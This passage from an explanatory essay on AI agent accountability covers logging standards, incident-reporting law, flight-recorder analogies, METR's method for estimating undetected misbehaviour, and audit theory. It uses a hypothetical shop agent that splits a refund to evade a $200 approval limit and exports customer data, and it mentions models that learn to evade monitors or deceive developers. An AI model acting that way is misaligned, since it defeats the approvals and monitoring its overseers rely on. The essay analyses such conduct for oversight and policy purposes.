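| The missing approval | Only if the provider has defined it as an event |
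| The export at call 13 | Probably, if the provider has identified exposed customer data as a hazard |
| The agent's reason for splitting the refund | Not necessarily |

The missing approval could qualify as an event under the CEN draft, whose definition includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A provider could log "total above $200, no approval received". But the provider has to think of this in advance, as with the scanners and approval screens discussed earlier.

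The draft's definition of harm would also encourage the provider to record some events more than others. It covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, and includes damage to property only if that could lead to one of these. An improper $320 refund costs the shop money but would rarely qualify. The exported list might, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. A log that met the standard could therefore be more useful to the nine customers than to the manager.

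### Reporting incidents

An authority has to ask for a log, but a company with a duty to report incidents must report them without being asked. In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argue that governments need such reports because tests before release can't reveal every risk that appears in use. They point to existing reporting systems in fields such as health care and transport, and think governments could start small and expand. Reports could also reveal gaps in existing rules, so that lawmakers needn't rely on guesswork.

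But reports are a poor way to count incidents. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents one year and companies report 6% of them, then agents cause 800 the next year and companies report 12%. The number of reports rises from 60 to 96 even though agents caused fewer incidents. If a regulator punished companies for filing more reports, they would soon report fewer incidents.

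Reports can still be valuable for finding causes, provided they contain enough information. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three groups, and the refund session could involve any of them:

- **System factors** come from development, such as training that rewarded the agent for closing complaints quickly.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and its tools, such as a refund tool that checks only one payment at a time.
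- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent handled the task, such as reading "$200 per refund" as permission to make several refunds.

A report that says only "agent exceeded refund limit" isn't much help, because different causes call for different repairs. Public incident databases rarely have enough evidence to identify the cause, because they depend on public or voluntary information and usually lack the agent's reasoning. Even developers with all the records can struggle to identify it. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial separately.

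Three current sets of rules show how much a company must report. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, so it will matter mainly once the postponed rules apply. Developers of the most capable models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet duties that already apply to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

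| Rules | Incidents covered | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious infrastructure disruption |
| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
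| California, SB 53 | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's deception category is the closest to the concerns of earlier sections. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly evades a shop's approval rule falls far below that risk threshold.

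None of the three would require a report on the refund session. The most likely reporting duty comes from the EU's older data protection law. If staff with no right to see the customer list could open it, the shop might have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the exposure was unlikely to put the customers at risk.

The public would see little of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The exemption protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but an outside researcher can't use a summary to check a developer's explanation of a particular incident.

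### Flight recorders and confidential reports

Aviation has separate systems for reconstructing accidents and for learning about dangers that haven't yet caused one. Flight recorders help investigators reconstruct accidents. One stores measurements such as speed and altitude, and another stores cockpit sounds. Both work automatically, so investigators don't have to rely on what the crew remembers or wants to tell them. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

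A recorder is useful only if someone has a reason to open it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Two years later, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts from pilots, controllers and others. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

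The action log is an agent's closest equivalent to a flight recorder. An investigator could use it to establish that the two $160 payments followed a refusal. A confidential report from a clerk could reveal that agents at several shops split refunds, or that managers had told staff to ignore the practice. The clerk might also know why the $200 rule existed, which no log would record.

Ezell and colleagues take another idea from aviation, a classification of causes that runs from unsafe acts by a crew up to poor supervision and the organisation's practices. It keeps investigators from stopping at the pilot's last mistake. The comparison is limited because a pilot, who can benefit from immunity, may volunteer something the recorder missed, while an agent's account is just more text from the system under investigation. Confidential reporting about agents therefore has to come from the people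 around them.

### Checking a developer's own record

Companies also use models internally before release, when no customer or outside incident database can reveal a problem. In October 2026 METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, proposed a way to assess the risk from such models. An assessor first surveys the developer's internal record of misbehaviour, then tests whether that record understates the risk.

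The second step is necessary because a clean record has several possible explanations. The model may behave well, the monitor may miss its misbehaviour, or the model may have learned what the monitor looks for. Planted cases, like the test refunds suggested earlier for checking the shop's scanner, can help to distinguish these. If a monitor catches a share c of planted cases and has recorded m real ones, a rough estimate of the true number is

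m / c

If the monitor caught 40% of the planted cases, a record of 12 incidents would suggest about 30 in total. The estimate will probably be too low if a model is trying to hide its misbehaviour, and it is useless when m is zero.

The same month, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment (pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

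Some of the examples behind METR's judgement don't appear in the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such details can be reasonable, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But readers then have to trust the reviewer, whose access depends on the developer's cooperation.

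SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it makes them publish. They must give a reason for each redaction and describe its nature as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least learn that something is missing. They must also keep the full text for five years.

### Do audits check the work or the paperwork?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of control instead of its work. They can't watch every treatment or lesson, so they check whether a hospital or school has procedures, follows them and documents that it does. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Some create paperwork that has little to do with their real work, which Power calls decoupling. Others reorganise the work itself around the audit's requirements, which he calls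 colonisation.

Either could happen at the shop. With decoupling, the shop would have a polished logging policy, a valid hash chain and an annual certificate, but its agents would keep splitting refunds. With colonisation, the shop might let agents handle only complaints that fit the form, and might turn away customers with unusual problems.

Power's argument applies well to the EU's progress so far. European Parliament Research found only one harmonised standard in print, and it covers a provider's quality management system. Such a standard can require a company to plan, document and review its work, but meeting it can't show that a particular agent behaved properly. This standard may have been published first because it was the easiest to agree on, though, and the Act has separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight.

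One reply to Power is that auditing the system is often the only practical option, because nobody can reread 14 million tool calls a year. If an auditor confirms that the payment software blocks any total above $200 without an approval code, that one check covers every session, provided the agents have no other way to pay.

Good evidence also shows that audits can change the work. *Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. To measure the effect without relying on the accounts, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The certain audit cut missing spending by eight percentage points. It also led to more jobs for relatives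 of project officials, so some of the gaming may have shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to object to.

Auditors' incentives also affect what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid the firms auditing their pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For some plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

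The ordinary audits in Gujarat were the empty ritual Power describes, so these experiments don't refute him. They suggest that audits work better when someone independent directly measures what is being audited. In the shop's case, an auditor whom the shop doesn't choose would compare a random sample of payments with the approvals register and ask the managers whether they really approved them.

### What fuller records cost

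Keeping records for outsiders also changes the organisation that keeps them. Shreya Chappidi and colleagues (2025) call this "accountability capture" in a paper of that name. The term echoes the computing scholar Philip Agre's 1994 argument that people reorganise an activity into standard steps so that a computer can track it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping about algorithmic systems was widespread, that internal and external demands for records could conflict, and that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them. A survey like this can show that such problems occur, but not how serious they are or whether the records were worth keeping despite them.

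An agent's log also records the people who work with it, which gives employees reason to worry. The CEN edition of ISO/IEC 24970 lists user inputs and overrides among the events a system can record. At the shop, these would show what each clerk typed, how often a manager overruled the agent and how long each approval took. The shop could use the approval times to find out whether managers were approving refunds without reading the requests, which would be a legitimate safety check. But it could also use them to rank managers by speed, which would give managers a reason to read less.

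Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but being told doesn't give them a say in what the log contains. If clerks expect every instruction to count against them, they may settle difficult cases by phone, much as the workers in Bernstein's factory hid their better methods from managers. The log would then lack the context that an investigator most needs.

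Fuller records also end up with fewer organisations. A monitoring company that serves a thousand shops could hold records of complaints, payments and staff decisions from all of them. Under the CEN draft, organisations are expected to gather logs from similar systems to improve their products. Combining these logs could reveal a fault that no single shop would notice, as the sample hospitals did with Legionnaires' disease. But it also gives the largest firms data that a smaller competitor or a public researcher can't get, and one break-in could expose everyone's data. Removing names gives only limited protection, because a date, an amount and an unusual complaint may be enough to identify a customer.

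According to the draft, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. These burdens are greater for a small shop than for a large chain, especially if the shop has to hire someone to justify which events it logs. A duty to log everything would therefore be hard to defend for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

Limits on how people may use a record can reduce some of these drawbacks. US law lets accident investigators publish relevant parts of a cockpit voice recorder transcript but forbids them to release the audio. A similar rule for agents could let an investigator replay the refund session but bar the shop from using the same file to rate its clerks.
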